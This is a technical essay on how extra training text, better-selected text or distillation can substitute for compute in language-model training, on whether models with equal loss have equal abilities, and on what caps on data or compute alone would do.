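Under the Chinchilla law, adding more text of the same kind never lowers training compute below the compute-optimal point. Extra data can still save compute if it makes an easier way of learning possible, lets developers select better text, or already contains the results of someone's computation.

### When a larger sample makes learning faster

A support vector machine is a program that sorts examples into two groups by giving each feature a weight. If training one for an hour on a thousand examples gives an error of 5%, an hour is also enough with ten thousand examples, because the developer can ignore nine thousand of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, asked whether using the extra examples could reduce the training time needed to reach the same error.

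It can, because a small sample and unfinished training both add to the error. A developer with barely enough data has to train almost to perfection, while one with more data can stop sooner and still reach the same error. For a method that updates the weights on one example at a time, their upper bound on training time is proportional to

1 / (1 − √(U_min/U))²,

where U_min is the least data with which the target error is possible. The table applies this formula.

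| Examples, relative to the minimum | Training time, relative to unlimited data | Local exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 460 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 130 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The exchange rate falls towards zero but never becomes negative, because the time per update doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The bound ignores constants, so only the shape of the curve is reliable. Experiments produced a curve of similar shape. Near the minimum dataset size, 10 to 20% more data cut training time about fivefold, an average exchange rate of 9 to 17. On one of the two datasets, four times as much data cut training time tenfold, a rate of about 1.7.

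Whether extra data saves compute depends on the algorithm. SVM-Light, an older program whose steps take longer on larger datasets, took 23 minutes to reach the target error with 330,000 news articles and 4.4 hours with 700,000.

The saving also depends on making more than one pass over the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro note that if a single pass is enough, the equal-error curve becomes L-shaped, and extra examples beyond the corner save no time. A compute-optimal language model already learns in a single pass, so it is at that corner. Their result is relevant to a developer who repeats text. Under the 2023 repetition law, a developer with all of the compute-optimal text needs about 30% less compute than one with a quarter of it.

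### Answers hidden in the data

In some problems, a little more data replaces an enormous amount of computation. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997), in *Computational Sample Complexity*, constructed the first provable cases, assuming the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and are used in cryptography. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, give a simpler construction based on SAT, the problem of finding values for n yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but in the worst case every known method of finding one takes time that grows exponentially with n.

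Each useful training example consists of the puzzle and a position in an encoded copy of the solution, and its label is the bit at that position. The learner has to predict the bits at the other positions.

With one example, the learner knows the puzzle. This is enough information to predict every label, because the learner can find the solution by trying all 2ⁿ combinations, but the search takes exponential time.

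If the number of examples is a large enough multiple of n, the labels include most positions of the encoded solution, so the learner can memorise them instead of solving the puzzle.

If SAT is as hard as most computer scientists believe, no fast learner can succeed with only a few examples. Suppose one needed just 20 labels. Someone with a new puzzle and no labels could run it on all 2²⁰ possible sets of labels, about a million. One of those sets is correct, and the learner's predictions from it would reveal the solution even if they contained some mistakes, because the encoding is an error-correcting code. Each candidate solution is quick to check, so a puzzle with 1,000 variables would take about a million fast runs instead of a search through some 10³⁰¹ combinations.

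Under a stronger version of that assumption, even a sample equal to a small fixed fraction of n still requires exponential time. Increasing the sample by a constant factor reduces the time to roughly n, so no single finite exchange rate between data and compute holds for all n.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, found the effect in a more natural problem. One of their examples is choosing an advertisement from the words in a search query. With n possible words and at most three in each query, roughly n examples contain enough information to learn a good rule that adds up word weights, but no fast method can learn one from so few if an assumption about random logic formulas holds. With about n³ examples, a program can simply store the most common label for every possible query. A better algorithm needs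 only about n² examples, which for a vocabulary of 10,000 words is still about 10,000 times the minimum.

The table works because it replaces a small set of candidate rules with a larger set that is easier to search. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012), in *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, describe this as a general technique. The larger set contains more rules that fit the sample by accident, so avoiding overfitting takes more examples. They acknowledge that their proven trade-off is for a synthetic problem. The increase in data can be much smaller than in the query example. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation* (2012) describes large speed-ups in removing noise from a signal when the amount of data grows by a constant factor.

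None of these results gives an exchange rate between data and compute for language models. The theorems compare the best possible algorithms for each sample size, while developers use much the same algorithm, at about 6N operations a token, whether they have a billion tokens or a trillion. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, because it studies neural networks trained by gradient descent. The networks had to predict whether an odd or even number of a few input bits were on, without being told which bits mattered. They could learn this with a large enough model, dataset or number of updates, or with enough luck, and wider networks needed fewer examples. But this task has a single rule, whereas a language model's loss averages over a huge number of patterns and falls smoothly.

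The two constructions also differ in where the labels come from. Clicks on advertisements are observations, so a larger sample of them does replace compute. In the SAT problem, someone must have solved the puzzle to produce the labels. Text contains a good deal of both kinds of data. A table of prime factors is like the SAT labels, since it saves the reader the factoring only because someone has already done it.

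### Better text

Selecting better text can lower the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss. Suppose each selected token is worth q ordinary ones. In the Chinchilla law, this divides B by q^β and leaves the other constants unchanged. At the compute-optimal split, the data term is always the same share of the reducible loss, so the best model size for a given loss stays the same and the number of tokens falls by a factor of q. Compute is 6ND, so it falls by the same factor. If selection also changes the exponents, the saving grows or shrinks with scale, and a small experiment isn't enough to determine how much compute a large run would save.

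*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the clearest estimate of the compute saved by better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took an openly published training recipe and a public corpus, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in things like architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which was drawn from a far larger crawl with much more sophisticated filtering.

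The study compared models using OLMES, a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. It did not use loss on a fixed text because the corpora resemble any given test text to different degrees. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 raised compute efficiency 12.0-fold, and the change in recipe raised it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, since adding a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, of which data contributes 1.5-fold and recipes 1.24-fold.

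A compute-optimal run at 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply, so the 12-fold gain at this scale probably comes more from the quality of the text than from its quantity.

The largest training runs use about a hundred million times more compute than this comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Patel and Han give several reasons why the result might not hold there. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, so they gain more from careful selection. Heavy filtering leaves less text, which a large run would have to repeat dozens of times. Much research on model design has also made large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable or saving memory, and a small-scale comparison can't measure that benefit.

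The benchmarks may also favour the newer corpora. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that researchers develop filters by training models and checking their benchmark scores, so the filters select text that suits the benchmarks. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite evidence that filtering with a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. Some of the 12-fold gain could therefore come from a closer match between the corpora and the benchmarks.

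*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses a method called BETR to deliberately match pretraining data to benchmarks. BETR ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions and by default keeps the top 10% of tokens. In over 500 training runs at 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, models trained on this data needed 4.7 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as models trained on unfiltered text, and 2.1 times less than models trained on DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered corpus. When BETR selected data for 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well as the baselines on the original ten benchmarks.

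The selection also implies a rough exchange rate between raw text and compute, which the paper doesn't report. Keeping a tenth of the text means collecting ten tokens for each one used. But the run on selected text needs about 2.2 times fewer tokens if the saving in compute is split evenly between model size and text, and 4.7 times fewer if it is all in the text. The developer therefore has to collect between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much raw text as for an unfiltered run to cut compute by a factor of 4.7, an average rate of between 1 and 2. So a surplus of ordinary text can replace compute, as long as the developer trains on only the best part of it.

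### The best filter depends on the compute

The gain from strict filtering shrinks as compute grows. With BETR, the best share of the text to keep rises from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³, though the second figure is an extrapolation from runs of at most 10²² FLOP. If that trend continued, keeping all the text would be best from about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested a related kind of filter at several model sizes and training lengths and found no clear trend after accounting for noise.

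Mohri and colleagues found a much clearer effect when they repeated the data. They took a random 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, keeping between 2.1% and 50% of it. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on the raw text and on each filtered version for many epochs, tuning weight decay, and measured loss on three cleaner text collections. The unfiltered text was the worst choice at low compute, but with enough training it beat all five filtered versions for models with 330 million parameters or more. It never did so for a 15-million-parameter model, apparently because the model lacked the capacity to learn from good text and junk at once.

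Large models could even learn from text that looks useless. Adding web pages with shuffled words to the training data lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model after enough training, perhaps because words like "France" and "Paris" still appeared together. Adding strings of random letters did little harm.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises quickly with the size of the pool. A billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on 670 million unfiltered tokens to do better than with RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, but about ten epochs on 10 billion tokens, which is 15 times the text and 150 times the compute. For a 240-trillion-token copy of Common Crawl, the projected threshold is near 10³⁰ FLOP, about a thousand times the compute of the largest training run so far. This projection extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens by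 a factor of 24,000, so the exact figure is unreliable, but filtering out the worst web pages very likely still saves compute at present scales.

Filtering therefore saves compute by discarding text, which suits developers who have more text than they have the compute to train on. Developers who are short of text should keep most of the pages that a filter would remove.

Selection can also change how a developer should divide compute between model size and text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl text by filtering, removing duplicates and rewriting. They fitted a scaling law to each version, using more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Both the exponents and the coefficients changed, but the changes often partly cancelled because versions with a higher exponent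 tended to have a higher coefficient too. The curves therefore cross, so the best version for a small run may not be the best for a large one.

At the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the fitted laws differ by up to 182-fold in the best number of tokens per parameter. These are long extrapolations, since that model used about 4,000 times the compute of an 8-billion-parameter run on 200 billion tokens, the upper end of the experiments behind the laws. Under the law for one version of the training text, a developer with ten times the compute should use a model 3 times as large and 3.3 times as much text, while under the law for another version, the model should only double and the text should grow fivefold.

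Their most striking result is that removing exact duplicates, which left 83% of the text, made training 100 times more compute-efficient according to the fitted curves. This looks unreliable, because the printed constants for the text before deduplication give an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens a loss of about 6, whereas the refitted Chinchilla law gives 2.1. Different test texts could explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. Deduplication may well save compute, but this fit is poor evidence for a hundredfold saving.

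Selecting from surplus text replaces some of the compute in the final training run, but choosing the filter takes labour and compute beforehand. Researchers test many candidate filters, training models and measuring the results for each. Patel and Han relay a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could do much of this testing. Anyone who downloads a published corpus benefits from the testing behind it without repeating it.

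### A stronger model's outputs

Distillation usually trains a small model, the student, to imitate a more capable one, the teacher. The teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so from the single example "she ordered a cup of", the student learns that "tea" and "coffee" are both likely and "gravel" isn't.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. With S for student and T for teacher, their law has the form

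L_S = L_T + g × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′.

The bracket shrinks as the student grows or processes more tokens. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher usually helps, but one that is too much better than the student produces a worse student, because the student can't imitate it well.

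Whether distillation saves compute depends on what the developer counts. The total is approximately

C = 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T,

for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. As an illustration, take a student with 7 billion parameters that processes 140 billion tokens, and let Chinchilla be the teacher.

| Part of the total | FLOP | Relative to training the student |
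|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Running the teacher | 2.0 × 10²² | 3.3 |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²³ | 100 |

Busbridge and colleagues find that distillation from an existing teacher gives a lower loss than ordinary training for the same compute, but only up to a limit that rises with the student's size. With enough compute or text, ordinary training always does as well. If the developer has to train the teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gives the lower loss. They say this is to be expected, because otherwise training a second model first would work better than learning from the data directly. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if it has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching a family of students.

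So distillation mostly transfers compute, but it also transfers data. The teachers in these experiments were trained on a different part of the corpus than the students, so the teachers' probabilities carried information from text the students never processed. Distilling one's own ensemble, as Kim and colleagues did, brings in no outside text, but the developer still has to use compute to train the ensemble.

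When the teacher belongs to another developer, its training compute isn't counted in the student's. In the example, the student's developer would use about 1% of the total compute and pay for access to the teacher. Companies that sell access often return only generated text rather than the full set of token probabilities. Each token is then a single draw from the teacher's distribution, so it carries less information, and the distillation law doesn't directly apply.

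The comparison changes if many students share the teacher. With a hundred students like this one, the teacher's training adds 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP per student, for a total of about 3 × 10²² FLOP each. That much compute could instead train the same 7-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way on about 760 billion tokens. A developer with plenty of text might do better with ordinary training, but one with only 140 billion tokens would have to go through them more than five times.

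## Whether equal loss means equal ability

A model trained for five passes over 140 billion tokens may reach the same loss as a smaller model trained once on more text. Nearly all the exchange rates so far treat the two as equally good. But loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes.

Under the single-pass law, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, a large model trained on a quarter of the compute-optimal text can match the loss of a small one trained on four times the optimal amount. Lack of text accounts for 81% of the large model's reducible loss but 29% of the small model's, and lack of parameters accounts for the rest. If text and parameters help with different tasks, the two models will have different abilities.

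### Where loss predicts benchmark scores

The most direct evidence that equal loss means equal ability comes from Qin and colleagues, who compared loss with benchmark results for their single-pass, repeated and paraphrased runs of models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They averaged accuracy over five tests: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), OpenBookQA (science questions), and RACE and SQuAD (reading comprehension). Models this small score close to zero on harder tests, such as GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA and HumanEval (programming), so for those they measured how well each model predicted the correct answer. On both measures, models with the same loss did about equally well whether they had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text.

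Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with 200 million training tokens and heavy compute. Errors on three easy question sets tracked validation loss for single models, ensembles and distilled models. They chose their recipes by loss before testing on these questions, so they couldn't have tuned the recipes to them.

Both results are for average scores of small models, so a gain on one task could hide a lower score on another. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 study of models with 150 million parameters, dropped five of its ten benchmarks because they couldn't distinguish between the models. On the other five, every model with lower loss than the baseline also had higher average accuracy, but ranking the models by loss gave a slightly different order from ranking them by accuracy.

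*LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that two models with similar loss on the same pretraining data also have similar losses on many other tasks, even if their architectures are very different. The relation changes when the pretraining data differ. Repeating a random sample of a corpus keeps the mix of subjects roughly the same, which may be why Qin and colleagues' runs follow the same relation so closely.

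Even with the same data, the training method can affect a model's ability at a given loss. *Nexus* (2026) reports better benchmark scores at nearly the same pretraining loss, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models with similar pretraining loss but different weight decay sometimes performed differently on later tasks. This matters for small corpora, where the best recipes use up to 30 times the usual weight decay.

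### Ability after the loss starts to rise

Repeating training data can also improve a model's answers while making its loss worse. Ni and colleagues trained an ordinary one-billion-parameter model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. Its validation loss eventually rose, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving.

The reason is that a multiple-choice test depends only on which answer the model rates most likely. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on the correct answer and 2.5 on a wrong one, and after more epochs the losses are 2.6 and 3.6. The model now predicts the correct answer less well, but the gap has doubled, so it is more likely to choose correctly. Ni and colleagues found that the loss rose on both correct and incorrect answers, but faster on the incorrect ones. They suggest that the model becomes overconfident about some passages, which raises the average loss without harming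 its choices much.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* similarly found that when a 7-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on worked solutions, its loss on held-out solutions rose while its accuracy on reasoning tests improved. One interpretation in the paper is that repetition brings out abilities the model already had. But in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), which trained models on a limited set of mathematical text for up to 180 epochs, accuracy began to fall when validation loss began to rise. So for some tests, a rate based on loss may overstate the compute needed to replace text, but a developer can't safely ignore a rising loss.

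### Copying and memorisation

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found damage that mostly did not show in the average loss. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, most of them new, with a small sample repeated many times. In one run, 100 million tokens repeated 100 times made up a tenth of the training. This raised the loss of a model with 800 million parameters almost to that of one with 340 million. Repeating the sample fewer times, or far more times, did little harm. The damage peaked around the point where the model had memorised the sample, and the researchers suspect that memorising it took up much of the model's capacity.

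The copying test measured a model's loss on a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens and was repeated the most harmful number of times, a model's overall loss was at worst that of a model 1.15 times smaller. On the copying test, some models did only as well as a model three times smaller. The repetition in training also damaged induction heads, the parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

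The paper doesn't calculate exchange rates, but its results imply very different ones for loss and copying. If a larger model trained on the same number of tokens suffered the same damage, making up for a 3% cut in unique text would take 1.15 times the compute to restore the loss and three times the compute to restore copying. Those figures correspond to exchange rates of about 5 and 36. Both rates are for the worst pattern of repetition, which a developer can avoid by repeating the whole corpus evenly, so they are weak evidence of the usual rate. They do show that the rate for the same cut in text can differ eightfold between two measures.

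Models with equal loss can also differ in how much of their training text they can reproduce. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a method for training on repeated children's stories that reached about the same loss on new stories as ordinary repetition. The method also closed at least half of the gap between the loss on new stories and the loss on the training stories, a sign of much less memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds that repetition reliably increases the amount of training text that people can extract from a model, and that larger models memorise text after fewer repeats. A developer who uses more epochs and a larger model in place of more text will therefore probably get a model that memorises more.

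### Recall and reasoning

Extra parameters seem to help recall more than reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256 and the number that process each token from 2 to 16. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved as the loss fell. Scores on two sets of mathematics problems improved at first, then got worse. Mathematical reasoning was best at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all the experts, while recall kept improving as that ratio fell.

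A developer who makes up for a shortage of training text by adding parameters might therefore get a model that is better at recall and worse at mathematics than you would expect from its loss. Reinforcement learning and extra compute when answering didn't remove the difference. But among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics, so the result depends on whether the developer uses the extra compute to process each token or only adds parameters that most tokens skip.

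Running the same layers several times has the opposite effect from adding experts. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), a model with 12 layers, each used twice, scored 34.3 on math word problems. A model with 24 separate layers scored 29.3, despite having twice the parameters and a lower loss. Repeating layers gave no such advantage on questions that the models had to answer from memory.

The best split between model size and text also depends on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Compared with the model that minimised average loss, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and used less text, while the best model for code was smaller and used more. The training mixture explained part of this difference, because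 increasing the share of code made the best model for code larger. But when knowledge and code had equal shares of relevant text, the best model for knowledge questions still had more parameters than the best model for code.

This means the exchange rate can't be zero for every skill at once. Suppose the best model for code at a given amount of compute has 30% fewer parameters than the best model for average loss. A run that is compute-optimal for average loss then has too little text for code, and its exchange rate for code is about 0.3 if code follows a law with the same exponents as before. If the best model for knowledge questions has 30% more parameters, the same run has more text than it needs for them, and the rate is about −0.2. Differences of this size are plausible, since Roberts and colleagues found that changing the validation set moved the best model size by over 30% at their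 smallest compute budget and by over 10% at the three largest.

### Rare facts

A smaller corpus may omit rare facts. If a developer keeps a random quarter of the documents, a fact that appears in only one document has a 75% chance of disappearing. The chance is 32% for a fact in four documents, about 6% for a fact in ten, and almost zero for a fact in a hundred. Under the 2023 repetition law, about 40% more compute restores the average loss after such a cut. The extra compute can't recover the missing facts, so the model reaches the same average by predicting other text better.

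Facts that remain may still be too rare to learn. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy on questions about a person or thing correlates strongly with the number of training documents that mention it. It also cites an estimate that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter.

A large model trained on little text can lack facts, but more text doesn't always give a small model the abilities of a larger one. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, controlling how often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. In simpler experiments with regression tasks, small models briefly learned a rare task after each group of examples, until updates for common tasks overwrote what they had learned.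 Training for up to ten times longer didn't lower their loss further.

### A corpus with one subject removed

The average exchange rate is least informative when the missing text is all about one subject. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested this with Rust, a programming language that made up 0.22% of their training text. They cut Rust documents to 3% of their usual share and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining text.

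Under the single-pass law, a compute-optimal run with 0.2% less text needs only about 0.0002% more compute to reach the same loss. If the missing 0.2% were all the Rust code, the average loss would barely change. Even if the loss on every Rust token rose by 1, a very large increase, the average over text with the usual share of Rust would rise by only 0.002.

Marosi and Antal compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one that had the same loss on other text:

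| | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting Rust terms | 52% | 76% |
| Generated Rust programs that compiled | 18% | 45% |

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found an even larger loss of ability in medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, removing medical text down to single tokens. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects didn't noticeably change.

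The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest model in the study, so the exact figure probably depends on extrapolation. Using 7,000 times more compute on the remaining text would not necessarily restore the ability, because the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones in medicine as scale increased.

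A model doesn't always lack an ability it wasn't directly trained in, because other text may teach part of it. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which nobody was ever in check. For a player's reply to a first check, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. The rest of the data supported other skills much less. A model never trained to predict the digit that closes a ring in a written chemical formula gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004.

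### What a rate measured in abilities would need

For an ability s, the exchange rate would be

−(dC / C) ÷ (dU_s / U_s), at a constant score on s,

where U_s is the number of unique tokens relevant to that ability and the rest of the text stays fixed. Deciding which tokens to count is difficult. Rathi and Radford note that text can improve an ability without containing any obvious knowledge of the subject, and the chess results are an extreme case.

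The test also has to distinguish between models at the sizes a researcher can train. Measuring the loss on correct answers helps when accuracy is near chance, but this loss may not track accuracy once a model overfits. Averaging many benchmarks reduces noise, but it would also hide the differences between subjects that the rate should measure.

The gap in scores then has to be converted into an amount of compute. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a study of models trained on satellite data, divides the gap by the gain in score from a tenfold increase in compute, then raises ten to that power. For example, if ten times the compute adds 5 points, a gap of 3 points corresponds to 10^(3/5), or about 4 times the compute. This works only if the score keeps rising with compute, and mathematics scores didn't when Nakamura and colleagues added experts. In *TESSERA v2*, training loss was almost unrelated to performance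 on later tasks, and choosing models by loss was equivalent to wasting two to five times the compute.

Marosi and Antal's chess experiments nearly provide such a rate. They removed 90% of the training signal for replies to check but left the moves in the text. Models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters then reached a given level of skill at these replies only after their loss on other positions had fallen a further 0.29 to 0.49. A scaling law for chess could convert that further drop in loss into extra compute, giving an average exchange rate for this one skill.

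## What a cap on one input alone would do

The objection to capping only text or only compute is that developers would use more of the other and end up with much the same models. For that to follow, four premises have to be true:

1. The uncapped input replaces the capped one at a finite rate.
2. It still does so after a cut as deep as the cap requires.
3. Developers can get enough of the uncapped input.
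4. Loss, which the exchange rates hold constant, tracks whatever the cap is meant to limit.

If all four hold, a cap makes training more expensive but doesn't limit what the models can do. They don't hold equally well for compute and data, as a tenfold cut in each shows.

### A tenfold cut in compute

Besiroglu and colleagues found exponents of α = 0.35 and β = 0.37 for the single-pass law, rounded to two decimals. With these exponents, the size term and the data term of a compute-optimal run both shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which is C^(−0.18). Cutting compute to a tenth therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.18, or 1.51.

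More text of the same kind doesn't help. The best run at the lower budget has 31% as many parameters as the original and uses 33% as much text. A developer who used all of the original text would have to shrink the model to a tenth of its original size, and the reducible loss would rise by 64%. So for ordinary text, the first premise is false under a compute cap if the original run was compute-optimal.

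The 51% depends on the exponents, and the other fits to the DeepMind and Olmo runs give values between 26% and 57%. The reducible loss it applies to is also small. For a run of Chinchilla's size, the refitted law gives a reducible loss of about 0.16 out of a total of 1.97, so the cut adds about 0.08.

Unlike more text, better text can replace compute. If each token were worth ten ordinary ones, such text would fully offset the tenfold cut in compute. Patel and Han compared corpora from 2019 and 2025 and found about a 12-fold gain from data at small scale. But that gain took the field six years, and much of it is already in the corpora developers use today.

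### A tenfold cut in data

If compute is unrestricted but the developer loses nine tenths of the text and uses each remaining token once, the data term grows by a factor of 10^0.37, or 2.34. It rises from 48.6% to 114% of the original reducible loss. Even an infinitely large model, which would remove the size term, would leave the reducible loss 14% higher than before.

The 14% rise is a limit no developer would reach. With the original compute, a developer can train a model ten times larger on a tenth of the text, which raises the reducible loss by 37%. With ten times the compute, the rise is 24%. Reducing it to 15% takes about 6,800 times the original compute.

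Repeating the text changes the result by an amount that depends on the scaling law. The table shows how much reducible loss rises after a tenfold cut in unique text.

| How the developer uses the remaining text | Original compute | Ten times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, with a larger model | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| Repeated, constant R* | 16% | 2% | 1% |
| Repeated, falling R*, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 15% | 15% |
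| Repeated, falling R*, 70 billion parameters | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The second row uses the 2023 law of Muennighoff and colleagues with its own exponents. Repetition can raise the effective data to 1.64 times the original corpus, but the discount for excess parameters limits the effective model size to 0.63 times the original. The two nearly cancel, so ten times the compute almost makes up for the missing text. Without the discount, the developer could more than make up for it.

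The last two rows use the law of Qin and colleagues, in which the ceiling on repetition falls as corpora grow. The model size stays fixed, and the original corpus has 20 tokens per parameter. Cutting it to 2 tokens per parameter raises R* from 1.5 to 3.8 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.6 to 1.5 at 70 billion. The effective data then levels off at 48% of the original corpus for the smaller model and 25% for the larger. At 70 billion parameters, six passes over the remaining text get almost all of the possible gain and use 60% of the original compute.

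These two rows depend on the model size being fixed. Qin and colleagues' law has no discount for oversized models, so if the developer also enlarges the model, it predicts a complete recovery with 2.7 times the original compute for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 10 times for the 70-billion-parameter one. The second prediction is hard to believe, because that run would train 1.6 trillion parameters on 140 billion unique tokens. With the 2023 discount added, even unlimited compute would leave the loss 24% and 42% higher, respectively. Nobody has trained models of this size on so little text, so it isn't clear whether the law is more accurate with or without the discount.

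The short law from Lovelace and colleagues is less favourable to the developer. For a run of Chinchilla's size with a tenth of the text, adding the law's penalty to the refitted single-pass law gives a best result about 40% worse than the original with standard weight decay, reached with about a third of the original compute. With strong weight decay, the best result is about 20% worse and takes about nine tenths of the original compute. Any further compute would be wasted, because it would go into more epochs or more parameters, and both increase the penalty. These estimates are rough because the constants come from different experiments.

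### How deep the cap goes

A tenfold cut in data is a larger intervention than a tenfold cut in compute. Compute-optimal text grows as C^0.49, where C is compute, so a developer who scales both inputs down together must cut compute by 99% to cut text tenfold. The next table compares cuts of several sizes to one input, with the other unlimited.

| Size of the cut | Compute cut | Data cut, each token used once | Data cut, repetition with constant R* |
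|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 13% | none | none |
| 4-fold | 28% | none | none |
| 10-fold | 51% | 14% | 1% |
| 40-fold | 94% | 90% | 64% |
| 100-fold | 129% | 167% | 127% |

The second premise is true for a mild data cap but false for a deep one. If the text were halved, developers would need between 7% and 26% more compute, which they would barely notice, so the objection is a good one against a mild cap. The premise fails for a deep cap because the developer is below the data floor. A hundredfold cut in text does about as much damage as a hundredfold cut in compute, even if the developer can repeat the text and has unlimited chips.

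The scaling laws give such different results for the tenfold cut because it lies near the floor. Some single-pass fits put the floor lower still. Under the Olmo fits, a developer could make up for the tenfold cut with 8 to 24 times the compute and no repetition. A data cap meant to work regardless of which scaling law is right would therefore have to cut data by much more than tenfold.

### Whether developers can get enough of the other input

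Only some developers could afford ten times the compute. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, a run of Chinchilla's size costs about $0.8 million, so a tenfold increase would add about $7 million. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the largest so far, it would add about $12 billion. Frontier training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so the industry would take about 17 months to reach that level anyway. A data cap would then act partly as a delay, since a frontier developer would use that growth to make up for the missing data.

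Under a compute cap, the developer already has enough text. A compute-optimal run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the main proposal discussed below, needs about 1.8 trillion tokens, a twentieth of Qwen3's dataset. The third premise is true here but adds little support to the objection because the first is false. The developer can use the surplus to select the best pages, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4.7 in the most favourable comparison above.

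A cap on training compute alone would also leave developers free to use surplus text to reduce the compute needed to run a model. A model half the size, trained on twice the text, takes the same training compute and half the compute per answer, and its reducible loss is only 3% higher. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends this to models that make many attempts at each problem. When training (6ND) and k attempts (2Nk) share one compute budget, it finds that the best choice is consistently a small model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla amount.

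### What the cap counts

A rule has to say which tokens and which operations count, and these definitions can matter more than the number in the rule.

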